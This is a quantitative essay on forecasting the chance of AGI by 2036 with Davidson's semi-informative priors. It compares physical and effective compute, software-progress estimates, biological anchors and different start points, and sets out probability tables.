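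There are good objections to this argument. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and extrapolated more than four orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. When they changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Their central figure also amounts to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, less than most estimates in the table. Growth in scale can't explain the gains in 2025, when capability rose with little growth in training compute. Scale probably accounts for a good part of software progress before 2023, when most of the growth in compute happened, and for less of it since.

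A compromise is to tie software to physical compute at the historical ratio. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, software contributed a little over 4 OOMs and physical compute about 7, a ratio of 0.6. A physical D of 3.1 would then become about 5.0, less than the 7.9 from steady progress of 3× a year. It falls back towards the physical figure if spending on compute stalls, which seems right if software depends on compute at all.

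### Better data and hidden teachers

Some of the measured gain comes from data instead of algorithms. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Anson Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap. Developers have moved from raw web text to text that they filter heavily, and often generate, to suit the tasks they want a model to do. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on data.

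Effective compute includes gains from both data and algorithms, since either can reduce the compute a developer needs for the same result. The source of a gain still matters for the forecast. Data aimed at particular tasks may raise test scores more than general ability. Producing data also takes labour and computation that the final training run doesn't include, so part of what looks like efficiency is work done outside that run.

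Distillation is the clearest case of effort moving from one training run to another. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT with only 3% of BERT's training compute. A chart of the compute needed to reach a fixed score would show this as a gain of more than 30×. But developers could not have made DistilBERT without first training BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability and does little to reach the new capabilities that matter for forecasting AGI.

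Ho, Denain and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled and still found a gain of 6× a year among the leaders. Some hidden distillation probably remains, since companies rarely reveal how they made their data. Anson Ho suspects that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 as a partial teacher for its reasoning model o3. Distillation is a bigger problem for total research compute. That series already includes the compute for the teacher's run and the synthetic data, so multiplying it by a gain that came from the teacher counts the same compute twice.

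### Adding up gains and changing paradigms

Gundlach and colleagues found that estimating software progress by multiplying the effects of individual improvements overstates the total. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and multiplied the separate gains. Including the switch from LSTMs, the product was 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×. For the four changes to the Transformer itself, the product was 3.55× and the combined gain was 1.33×. A modern system may do badly when researchers swap in an old part that doesn't suit the rest of it, which makes each improvement seem more important than it was.

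This objection applies to forecasts that multiply the gains from separate techniques, but not to the main estimates, which compare whole models with one another. Estimates for single post-training methods usually range from 5× to 30×, but combining ten of them will not yield anything close to 5¹⁰.

A change of paradigm is a deeper problem for effective compute. The efficiency gain of a Transformer over an LSTM is meaningful because an LSTM with enough compute could, in principle, reach the same score. If an old method levels off below the new method's score, no amount of compute will close the gap, and the efficiency gain is undefined. Effective compute in the old method's units then can't measure the new method. If AGI needs a method as different from the Transformer as the Transformer is from the chess programs of the 1970s, the trend in Transformer efficiency may be a poor guide to how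 close anyone is to AGI.

One reply is that a new paradigm is a large jump in effective compute, and that spreading probability over many orders of magnitude already allows for such jumps. This holds if the old method could have reached AGI with some finite amount of compute. Otherwise, physical compute is the safer unit, because operations are counted the same way whatever program runs them.

### The years before 2012

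Davidson's start point is 1956, so a forecaster who adopts effective compute needs a value for software progress since then, which nobody has. The main estimates for language models and image classifiers begin in 2012. They rely on tests that did not exist in the 1950s and that the programs of that time could not have attempted.

The simplest remedy is to assume no software progress before 2012, which sets the multiplier to 1 for those years. Physical compute for the largest training run has grown by 21.2 OOMs since 1956. Software adds 4.3 OOMs from 2012 to 2023, by the 2024 estimate, and another 1.4 OOMs at 3× a year or 3 OOMs at 10× a year for the three years since. F is then 27.0 or 28.5. Both values are too low because AI programs did improve before 2012, and an F that is too low makes the probability too high.

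Extrapolating modern rates of software progress back to 1956 gives an impossible result. At 3× a year, software would have improved by 27 OOMs between 1956 and 2012. Since the start point is about 6.5 × 10⁵ FLOP, a 2012 program could have matched the best program of 1956 with a tiny fraction of one operation.

Older records give a slower rate of software progress. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware over several decades. By Davidson's figures, the price of compute fell by about 9.6 OOMs between 1956 and 2012, which would put software progress at 4.8 to 9.6 OOMs. The one-operation limit narrows this range to 4.8 to 5.8. Grace called such estimates optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems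 on which progress is fast.

The third remedy is to start late, which avoids the missing years. Davidson's starting point of 10²¹ FLOP gives a physical F of 6.0. If AI passed that level about eight years ago, software progress adds 3.8 OOMs at 3× a year and 8 OOMs at 10× a year.

| OOMs of effective compute, largest run | Software at 3× a year | Software at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| F from 1956, no software progress before 2012 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
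| F from 1956, extrapolated from older fields | 31.8 to 32.8 | 33.3 to 34.3 |
| F from 10²¹ FLOP | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| D to the end of 2036, median forecast | 7.9 | 13.1 |

Extrapolating over the missing years raises F by only about a fifth, while the choice between 3× and 10× a year raises D by two-thirds. The larger problem with a 1956 start is that it mixes a guess about fifty-six years of software with measurements of the last fourteen. A late start uses only the period researchers have measured, so it suits effective compute better. But it also leaves out most of the record of failure, which is reasonable only for a forecaster who thinks the early attempts had no real chance. Physical compute is better for anyone who wants to count the whole record since 1956.

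### Counting the same research twice

Davidson's overall estimate gives weight to both researcher-years and compute. Physical compute is a separate input from researcher-years, but effective compute mixes the two because it also counts algorithmic improvements, which come from researchers' work.

If the number of AI researchers doubles while the largest training run stays the same size, measured effort increases in the researcher-year model but not in the physical compute model. It also increases in an effective compute model once the extra researchers find better methods. A forecaster who averages the researcher-year and effective compute models to balance people and machines therefore counts the new researchers twice and gives people too much weight.

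The overlap with total research compute is larger. Cotra treats research labour and compute for experiments as contributing roughly equally to better algorithms. Tadepalli uses a similar formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labour grows 11% a year, Davidson's figure for the field, and research compute triples each year, then compute accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth in research input. Most software progress would then come from experiments already included in total research compute. Similarly, in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, software grows at a fixed multiple of the growth in experiments, so adjusting for it only rescales the series.

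The software adjustment therefore best suits the largest training run, which leaves experiments out. Multiplying world computing capacity by the algorithmic gain at the frontier would also credit small users with an improvement they can't obtain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a scale within reach of a hobbyist, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade.

A forecaster can avoid the double count by pairing researcher-years with physical compute, or by using effective compute and dropping researcher-years. But a count of human researchers misses the work of AI agents, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to that work. Cotra estimates that AI has made the company's researchers perhaps ten times as productive. Researcher-years therefore overlap less and less with effective compute, and the first option leaves out a growing part of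 the research that produces new algorithms.

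## Setting a prior that fits the chosen series

M, the median effort a forecaster expects at the start point, is harder to set than F or D because records of past computation don't contain it. M must also be in the units of the chosen series. Suppose the largest training run grows as in the median forecast and software improves 3× a year. Physical compute would then take about 65 years to grow by 20 OOMs, and effective compute about 25. If a forecaster sets M at 20 for physical compute and keeps that value for effective compute, the expected wait falls by more than half without any new evidence about AI.

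An error in M matters as much as an equal error in F, because the working formula contains only their sum. In Davidson's calendar-year example, one forecaster starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and counts 139 failed trials before 1956 (ancient years count for less, since technology moved slowly). Another forecaster, who starts in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239, will agree with the first about every later year.

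### Converting researcher-years into compute

Davidson's first method begins with the calendar-year prior, because history offers many examples of how many years ambitious research takes and hardly any of how many operations. The median there is 299 years. He had already converted it to researcher-years by assuming that a typical field grows 4.3% a year. Growth at that rate for 299 years comes to about 18.5 doublings of all researcher-years to date. (Compounding once a year gives 18.2, a difference too small to matter.)

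The second conversion needs an exchange rate between people and machines, which Davidson calls X. One doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest training run. He set X at 5, and a doubling is 0.301 OOMs, so:

**M = 18.5 doublings × 5 × 0.301 ≈ 28 OOMs**

If the count starts from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956, this puts the median requirement at about 10³⁴ FLOP, several million times what GPT-6 Astra used.

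X is the percentage rise in AI technology from 1% more researcher-years divided by the percentage rise from 1% more compute, which makes it a ratio of two elasticities. (One of Davidson's footnotes inverts this ratio, but his definition and results both require the version given here.) X is constant only if people and compute substitute for each other in the way economists call Cobb-Douglas. Otherwise it varies with the amounts of each.

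An X of 5 is consistent with the common view that bigger training runs drove recent progress, because compute has grown much faster than researcher-years. Training compute growing 5× a year doubles 2.3 times annually. Researcher-years growing 11% a year double only 0.15 times, which at X = 5 is worth 0.75 doublings of compute. Compute would therefore account for about three-quarters of the progress.

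Davidson took X from the 44-fold efficiency gain in matching AlexNet on the ImageNet image benchmark, which is 5.5 doublings in seven years. If researcher-years grew 11% a year, they doubled about once in those seven years, so one doubling of research gave the equivalent of about 5.5 doublings of compute.

Both halves of that calculation are uncertain. Davidson's sources for the growth in AI researchers range from 3% to 21% a year. At 21%, researcher-years doubled 1.9 times and X falls to about 3. At 3%, they doubled 0.3 times and X rises to 18. M would be anywhere from 16 to 102 OOMs.

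The figure of 44 is also less certain than it looks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that it would have been 30 if AlexNet's designers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the newer models' advantage also comes from a smoother schedule for reducing the size of each training step, which often raised measured efficiency 2 to 4 times. These choices change X by only one or two doublings. A more basic problem is that the method attributes the whole gain to researchers. Compute for experiments was also growing quickly, and any part of the gain that came from it should not count towards X.

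Software has also improved faster since then than the ImageNet result suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how this threw off Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast. Cotra started from the same ImageNet result and marked it down to about 30% a year, while later estimates put progress at about 200%. The correction brings AGI much closer in Cotra's model, but in Davidson's conversion it lowers the chance of AGI from a given amount of physical compute. Progress of 200% a year for seven years is 11 doublings, so X becomes about 10 and M about 59. The chance falls because if a doubling of research produces more progress, a doubling of compute counts for less by comparison. But an M of 59 puts the median above 10⁶⁰ FLOP, which is implausibly high and a good reason to stay near X = 5.

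Using X with effective compute counts software progress twice, once in M, because X is a rate of software progress, and again in F and D, which include all efficiency gains. If physical compute stopped growing and software gained X doublings for each doubling of researcher-years, M, F and D would all be researcher-year figures multiplied by X. The X would cancel, and the forecaster would get the same probability as with researcher-years. Growth in physical compute adds to F and D but not to M, because Davidson set that median for research alone. An M of 28 therefore fits physical compute.

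### Biological anchors

Davidson's second method sets the median directly in FLOP using biological anchors. Each anchor is an estimate of the computation in a natural process that produced intelligence, taken as a rough guide to what AGI will need. Davidson did not take any of the anchors literally, and he admitted that they break the rule that his isolated observer knows nothing about how AI works. He included them because they gave similar answers to the first method.

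The lifetime anchor compares the computation used to train an AI with the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The hypothesis is that AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time the largest training run uses that much. Davidson counts from the compute one dollar bought in 1956, 6.5 × 10⁵ FLOP, so M, the number of orders of magnitude from there to 10²⁴, is 18.2.

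The evolutionary anchor compares the development of AI with the evolution of the brain. Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems, from the first neurons to modern humans, performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Here too, the hypothesis is that there is an even chance of AGI by that level. The count starts at 10²¹ FLOP, the compute needed to run a brain for two weeks, so M is 20.

The two targets are 17 OOMs apart, but the values of M are nearly equal because the start points are 15 OOMs apart. The anchors differ in how much failure they had accumulated by 2020, which was 17.7 OOMs for the lifetime anchor and only 2.5 for the evolutionary anchor. The lifetime anchor also implied about even odds that AGI would already exist by then.

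The 10²¹ start fits poorly with the lifetime anchor. Combining them makes M only 3, which amounts to an even chance that AGI arrives within one narrow band of compute just above the start. The formula then gives a 38% chance of AGI by 2036 on Davidson's low spending forecast and 54% on his high one, which he thought far too confident for such speculative premises. The late start also rules out AGI that runs on much less computation than a brain, a possibility that anyone who takes the lifetime comparison seriously should allow.

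Training runs have since exceeded the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 used just under 10²⁴ FLOP, GPT-4 about twenty times 10²⁴, and GPT-6 Astra about a thousand times 10²⁴. This is weaker evidence against the anchor than it may appear, because a forecaster who accepted the anchor in 1956 would have given a 46% chance of reaching today's level without AGI (18.2 / (18.2 + 21.2)).

The anchors also suit different series. A childhood is one learner's training, so it compares naturally with a single training run. Evolution was a search in which nearly every attempt failed, and the 10⁴¹ FLOP includes those failures. Total research compute also includes failures, so the evolutionary anchor arguably fits it better than the largest run, to which Davidson applied it. With the same start at 10²¹ FLOP, M is again 20.

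A forecaster who uses effective compute has to decide which year's algorithms the 10⁴¹ FLOP assumes, and the biology can't settle that. The choice doesn't affect F and D, but it does affect M when M comes from an absolute quantity. For example, the largest training run passed 10²¹ FLOP around 2018. If AGI would take 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, M in effective compute is about 21 when software improves 3× a year and 22 when it improves 10×. If it would take 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, the requirement is much larger in 2020 terms, and M is 24 or 28. Cotra stated the requirements for 2020, so 21 or 22 is the natural reading, but a forecaster who takes the anchor to mean about 10⁴¹ FLOP with whatever algorithms exist when AGI arrives has no fixed M.

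The evolutionary figure is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for Cotra's version, which would raise M to 24. On Davidson's high spending forecast, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 22% to 19%, so even an error of four OOMs has a limited effect. Astral Codex Ten found much the same in Cotra's model, where the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out and keeping only the middle anchor barely changed the forecast. The forecast's error came mainly from its growth rates.

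### Spreading the probability evenly

Anyone who takes evolution seriously as evidence may feel that a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low, and wonder why it isn't 90%. If blind selection found general intelligence with that much computation, surely engineers should be able to.

The working formula handles such an end-point badly. Putting 90% of the probability below 10⁴¹ while starting from 10²¹ requires M = 2.2, which makes the median requirement 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. The formula always puts the most probability near the start, so assigning a high probability to requirements below a distant end-point also makes it likely that AGI is close.

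Davidson's alternative is a log-uniform distribution, which gives every OOM between the two limits the same probability. There are 20 OOMs from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹. He reserved 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than evolution did, which leaves 4% for each OOM. As developers use up OOMs without success, the probability from those moves to the ones that remain:

**P(AGI in the next D, given F of failure) = 0.04 × D/(1 − 0.04 × F)**

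Failure to reach AGI changes the two models' forecasts in opposite directions. On the evolutionary anchor, the chance that the next OOM brings AGI was 4.8% at the start point, is 3.7% today and will be 3.2% at 10³¹ FLOP. On the log-uniform model it was 4%, is 5.3% today and will be 6.7% at 10³¹ FLOP. The evolutionary anchor has no end-point, so a long run of failures suggests that AGI is hard, whereas the log-uniform model has one, so each failure leaves fewer OOMs in which AGI could arrive.

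Davidson left the log-uniform model out of his final weighting. Of the 30 percentage points that compute had in his central estimate, he gave 15 to the evolutionary anchor, 10 to the lifetime anchor and 5 to the conversion through researcher-years.

### Checking the formula against Davidson's figures

Davidson calculated his probabilities with code that used increases of 0.01%, and the fraction D/(M + F + D) should reproduce them. He forecast 2 OOMs from cheaper compute, plus 1.3 for a $100 million run or 4.3 for a $100 billion run, so D is 3.3 or 6.3. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 as seen from 2020, with Davidson's figure in brackets.

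| Model | M | F in 2020 | $100 million run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, X = 5 | 28 | 17.7 | 7% (7%) | 12% (13%) |
| Lifetime anchor | 18.2 | 17.7 | 8.5% (8.9%) | 15% (16%) |
| Evolutionary anchor | 20 | 2.5 | 13% (13%) | 22% (22%) |
| Log-uniform | none | 2.5 | 15% (15%) | 28% (29%) |

The agreement is close enough that a forecaster can use the formula instead of the code. The formula is also close for other values of X. At X = 1 it gives 13% and 21%, compared with Davidson's 13% and 22%, and at X = 10 it gives 4.4% and 7.9%, compared with his 4.4% and 8.1%.

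The check resolves two discrepancies in Davidson. One of his tables is headed "aggressive: $100 million", but the text describes a $100 billion run and the table's figures fit only that sum, so the heading is a misprint. He also gives the fall in the price of compute as 11 OOMs in the main text and 13.5 in a footnote. With 13.5, the lifetime anchor would give 7.6% and 13% instead of his 8.9% and 16%, so his calculations must have used a figure near 11.

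The lifetime anchor depends heavily on the price history because its target is fixed in FLOP. If the start point is 2.5 OOMs lower, M and F each rise by 2.5, so their sum rises by 5. If M is instead converted from X, only F changes. A forecaster who is unsure of the start point should therefore be more careful with an absolute anchor than with a converted median.

### Series that have no anchor

World computing capacity has no obvious biological counterpart, and total research compute has one only if the count begins at 10²¹ FLOP. Davidson's X applies to the largest run. For the remaining cases, a forecaster can choose a reference growth rate, as Davidson did for researcher-years with his 4.3%. He did not do this for compute, but the arithmetic carries over to any series:

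**M = 299 years × reference growth in OOMs a year**

If a series has grown at the reference rate since 1956 and keeps doing so until 2036, then M, F and D are 299, 70 and 10 times the same number. That number cancels, so the probability is the calendar-year answer of 2.6%. Growth faster than the reference rate raises the probability, and slower growth lowers it. Starting the count in 2000 doesn't change M, just as in Davidson's calendar-year model.

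Everything then depends on the reference rate. The obvious candidate is the pace that computing has kept up over decades, as in this table.

| Series | Reference growth | OOMs a year | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | Budgets grow 4.3% a year and compute gets cheaper at its 1956–2020 pace | 0.19 | 57 |
| World computing capacity | 58% a year, as from 1986 to 2007 | 0.20 | 59 |
| Total research compute, adjusted for software | The first row plus software gains half as large to equally large as those from cheaper compute | 0.28 to 0.36 | 83 to 108 |

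The software range in the last row comes from Grace's review of older fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports a faster long-term rate. Commercial programs for a class of optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on unchanged hardware, or 0.28 OOMs a year. But the head of a company that sells such programs designed the benchmark, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no faster sustained progress in any related field, so the figure is better used as an upper limit than as a typical rate.

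These references make sense if forecasters have already allowed for cheaper computing, which has been normal in AI research since 1956. A forecaster who puts AGI at 299 years presumably has, and should count only growth beyond it as extra effort. However, Davidson's 1/300 rests on comparisons with other ambitious technologies, whose researchers mostly had tools that improved far more slowly. This is a reason to use a lower reference, which would make AGI correspondingly more likely.

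Lowering the reference rate to 4.3% a year, the growth of research budgets alone, is a problem, though. It gives an M of 5.5, which is the same as setting X to 1, so that a tenfold increase in compute is worth as much as a tenfold increase in researchers. Davidson's X = 5 implies an intermediate rate, since an M of 28 over 299 years is 24% a year. For a series without an anchor, a sensible range runs from that 24% to the long-run rates in the table, which puts M between 28 and about 59 in physical compute. This range is uncomfortably wide, but the problem isn't unique to compute. When Davidson doubled the reference rate for researcher-years from 4.3% to 8.6%, his probability for 2036 fell from 8% to 5%.

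These values of M are useful for setting the chance of AGI per OOM near the start point, not for estimating how much compute AGI requires. An M of 57 implies a median above 10⁶⁰ FLOP for total research compute. That is vastly more than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution, and reaching it would take three centuries of 55% annual growth, which can't happen. At the start point, an M of 57 gives each OOM a roughly 1 in 57 chance of bringing AGI, and over the next few OOMs the formula depends on little else. The method is therefore tolerable for a ten-year forecast but not for a forecast to 2100, which would depend on a part of the distribution that can't be right.

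### Whether a first trial means anything

Some critics reject the whole procedure because, they argue, there was no first trial at building AGI and no sensible probability to assign to one. Inventions need prerequisites. Thousands of ancient Greek craftsmen working for centuries would not have produced an electric light bulb, but by the 1870s, with good vacuum pumps and a theory of electricity, several inventors were close at once. The chance of success was zero for a very long time and then rose steeply, which does not fit a model in which every attempt has the same chance.

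The objection is especially hard to answer for compute. A forecaster can compare the first year of AI research with the first year of other projects, but nobody has an intuition for the chance that AGI would have appeared when the largest run grew from $1.00 to $1.01 worth of computing at 1956 prices.

Davidson replies that the forecaster doesn't need trials and can instead start with a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI takes more than n OOMs is M/(M + n). The probability per OOM is M/(M + n)², which falls to a quarter of its initial value at n = M. The first-trial probability is the value of this probability per OOM at n = 0. The forecaster can use the two anchors to estimate how much compute AGI will take.

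This reply works better for the light bulb example than it may seem to. Suppose AGI becomes possible only above some sharp threshold of compute. A forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold lies should still spread probability over the places it could be, as the distribution does. The forecaster's uncertainty can therefore be smooth even if the actual chance of success is not constant. The reply works less well if the missing prerequisite is an idea that compute does nothing to bring closer, since the chosen series is then the wrong measure of effort.

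Davidson acknowledged that this reply gives up Laplace's reasoning about repeated trials, which was the reason for using this particular curve. The choice of shape then needs a separate defence, and his is that the shape matters little. For calendar years, he compared his curve with a flat distribution that starts at the same height. Switching to the flat distribution raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9% to 16% with 1/100. He concluded that any reasonable alternative would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

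That claim holds for compute today but may not for long. The chance of AGI from the next OOM of compute is 1.4 times as high under the log-uniform model as under the evolutionary anchor. The ratio passes 2 at 10³¹ FLOP, which the largest run reaches by 2036 in the fast forecast. The difference depends on whether the forecaster believes there is an upper limit on the compute AGI could need.

Part of the original objection also still holds. The curve is highest at the very start, where success was least likely. With an M of 28, it gives a 15% chance that AGI needs no more than the first five OOMs above one dollar's worth of 1956 computing, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which a modern phone can do in a fraction of a second. Dropping those five OOMs from the record of failure and keeping M at 28 raises Davidson's 2036 figures for X = 5 by only about one percentage point. The correction is larger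 with a smaller M, so a forecaster with a low median has more reason to start the count late.

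## The probabilities each choice implies

Suppose nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026. The chance that somebody does by the end of 2036 is then D/(M + F + D), where M is a forecaster's median estimate, at the start point, of the effort AGI will take, F is the effort spent without success from the start point to the end of 2026, and D is the effort from then to the end of 2036, all in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Changing the series or unit changes all three numbers, so it helps to work through one case before comparing the others.

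### One case in full

One choice is to measure effort by the physical compute of the largest training run, counting from 10²¹ FLOP. The evolutionary anchor implies a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP, so M is 20. Training GPT-6 Astra took just under 10²⁷ FLOP, so F is 6.0.

The simplest forecast extends the trend of 5× a year, or 0.70 OOMs, which comes to 7.0 over ten years:

**7.0/(20 + 6.0 + 7.0) = 21%**

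Nobody could pay for this. On a cheaper path, growth stays at 5× a year until the end of 2030 and then drops to 1.5×. A constant budget would buy roughly 1.5× growth, because the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved 1.49× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Four years at 0.70 OOMs a year and six at 0.18 add up to 3.9 OOMs, so the chance falls to 3.9/29.9, or 13%. About three-quarters of that 13% comes from the first four years, when the record rises fastest. Even this path needs a cluster costing $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion in 2030, depending on how quickly compute gets cheaper.

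An error in the current record would hardly change the two answers. If Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were still the record, F would be 5.7, and the answers would still be 21% and 13%. They also hold if the record is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes F 6.1. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives that estimate for the largest model of 2026 (probably Anthropic's Mythos 5).

Now repeat the calculation in effective compute, with 2020 as the reference year and software progress of 3× a year. Ten years of software add 4.8 OOMs to D. The record of failure grows too. The largest run passed 10²¹ FLOP about eight years ago, and eight years of software add 3.8 OOMs to F, which becomes 9.8. M becomes 21. The chance is 11.8/42.6, or 28%, if the 5× trend continues, and 8.7/39.5, or 22%, if growth slows after 2030. (A forecaster who ignores software progress before 2020 gets 29% and 23%.)

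If software improves 10× a year, it adds 10 OOMs to D instead of 4.8, but the probabilities rise only to 32% and 28%. Faster software progress in the past also means that developers have already tried more effective compute without reaching AGI, so F rises to 14.0.

Moving the start point to 1956 lowers the estimate. With X = 5, Davidson's conversion from researcher-years gives an M of 28 for the physical series, and F is 21.2. The two growth paths then give probabilities of 12% and 7%, a little over half of what they gave with the later start.

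### Every series in both units

The table below uses slow and fast forecasts for each series instead of the simple growth paths above. For the largest run, the slow forecast assumes a $30 billion cluster in 2030 and the fast forecast assumes a $1 trillion cluster. For world AI capacity, the slow forecast assumes that yearly investment stays at $1 trillion and the fast forecast assumes that it grows 40% a year. The fast forecast for research compute is capped at 3.8 OOMs, because research can't use more chips than exist.

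| Series and unit | Start point | M | F | D, slow | D, fast | AGI by 2036, slow | AGI by 2036, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, physical | 10²¹ FLOP | 20 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.5% | 13% |
| Largest run, physical | $1 of compute in 1956 | 28 | 21.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Largest run, effective (3× a year) | 10²¹ FLOP | 21 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 18% | 22% |
| Largest run, effective (10× a year) | 10²¹ FLOP | 22 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 25% | 28% |
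| Total research compute, physical | 10²¹ FLOP | 20 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.3% | 12% |
| Total research compute, effective (3× a year) | 10²¹ FLOP | 21 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 18% | 21% |
| World AI capacity, physical, low M | 2000 | 28 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| World AI capacity, physical, high M | 2000 | 59 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| World AI capacity, effective (3× a year) | 2000 | 98 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 5.6% | 6.5% |

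F for research compute comes from the five largest developers' total of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The effective row for research compute assumes that the series passed 10²¹ FLOP in 2018, as the largest run did. The series probably passed that level earlier, and using 2016 instead would lower both results by about one percentage point.

The two physical rows for world capacity use M values of 28 and 59, the ends of the range for a series without an anchor. F compares today's AI chips with all the computers of 2000.

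The effective row for world capacity involves more guesswork. Its M is the 59 plus software progress at the pace of older fields such as chess, which gives a range of 85 to 111 with a midpoint of 98. F includes 5.7 OOMs of software progress since 2012 and about 1.5 for the previous twelve years. Few users outside the leading companies get the full 3× a year, so the row's estimate of software progress is generous.

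The probabilities range from 2.6% to 28%. The physical rows are all 13% or lower, while the effective rows for the largest run and research compute are all 18% or higher. Some rows deserve less trust than others, because software progress of 10× a year is near the top of the sensible range and the effective row for research compute counts some experiments twice.

These figures are also lower than Davidson's in 2021, although the arithmetic is the same. With the evolutionary anchor and a $100 billion training run, Davidson gave a 22% chance of AGI by 2036. He forecast 6.3 OOMs of growth after 2020, and the record has already risen 3.5. The remaining 2.8 give a chance of 2.8/28.8, or about 10%. His 22% combined a 13.5% chance that AGI would arrive during the first 3.5 OOMs with a 10% chance that, if it did not, it would arrive during the rest. A forecaster who kept all his assumptions would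 therefore have gone from 22% to 10% just by seeing no AGI so far.

### How plausible the two forecasts are

Compute growth will probably slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. Epoch AI also expects each further tenfold increase in compute to lengthen the time between starting a project and releasing the product. A gigawatt data centre already takes about two years to build.

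Supply may limit growth as well. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that world AI compute historically grew 3.4× a year and now grows about 2.2× a year. It expects growth to fall to 1.25× a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If growth fell evenly to 1.25× and stayed there, world capacity would rise by about 1.5 OOMs by 2036, slightly less than in the slow forecast.

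Still, the slow forecast for the largest run looks too low. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw compute of frontier training systems has grown about 3.55× a year, and expects the slowdown only after 2028. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* expects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. That is 1.3 OOMs above GPT-6 Astra, so most of the slow forecast's 1.8 OOMs would be reached within two years.

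The hardware for much of this already exists. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 30% utilisation, it could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months, ten times as much as GPT-6 Astra took. If the record reached 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and spending then stopped growing, D would be 2.3 and the chance of AGI would be about 8%, compared with 6.5% in the table.

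Both forecasts assume that computing speed per dollar grows 1.35× each year. At the newer rate of 1.49×, every physical D would be 0.4 higher, and the chance for the largest run with the late start would be 7.9% in the slow forecast and 15% in the fast one. But the lower rate is safer for a ten-year forecast, because the newer one covers less than four years of uneven growth. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

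### Why software counts for more when compute slows

Software progress at 3× a year adds 4.8 OOMs to D however fast physical compute grows. In the fast forecast for the largest run, those 4.8 OOMs are a little over half of D, and switching from physical to effective compute raises the chance of AGI from 13% to 22%. In the slow forecast, they are nearly three-quarters of D, and the switch raises the chance from 6.5% to 18%.

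In the extreme case, the record never rises again. Measured in physical compute, D would then be zero, and so would the chance of AGI. Measured in effective compute, D would still be 4.8 and the chance 13%.

The spending forecast therefore matters less when effort is measured in effective compute. In physical units, the fast forecast gives twice the probability of the slow one. With software progress of 10× a year, they differ by only three percentage points, and a forecaster who uses that rate is in effect forecasting software rather than compute.

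This assumes software improves at a fixed rate on its own, which is doubtful. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, better algorithms come from experiments, and software gains 0.95 OOMs for every OOM of growth in experiment compute. If the slow forecast for research compute is right, software would gain 2.1 OOMs by 2036 instead of 4.8. The table shows how the result changes for the largest run, counted from 10²¹ FLOP.

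| Assumption about software | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None (physical compute) | 6.5% | 13% |
| Follows research compute | 11% | 20% |
| 3× a year regardless | 18% | 22% |

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that software adjusts quickly to a change in compute growth. The gap between software's actual growth rate and the rate the theory predicts halves within months while compute is growing fast, and a little more slowly once compute growth falls. A slowdown in spending around 2030 would therefore slow software progress well before 2036. On this theory, the effective rows in the main table are too high in the slow forecast and about right in the fast one.

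But the theory leaves out the labour of AI agents. If agents can improve algorithms without many more experiments, software could keep improving at the same pace even when compute stalls. METR's findings at Anthropic give that possibility some support. This question matters most in the slow forecast.

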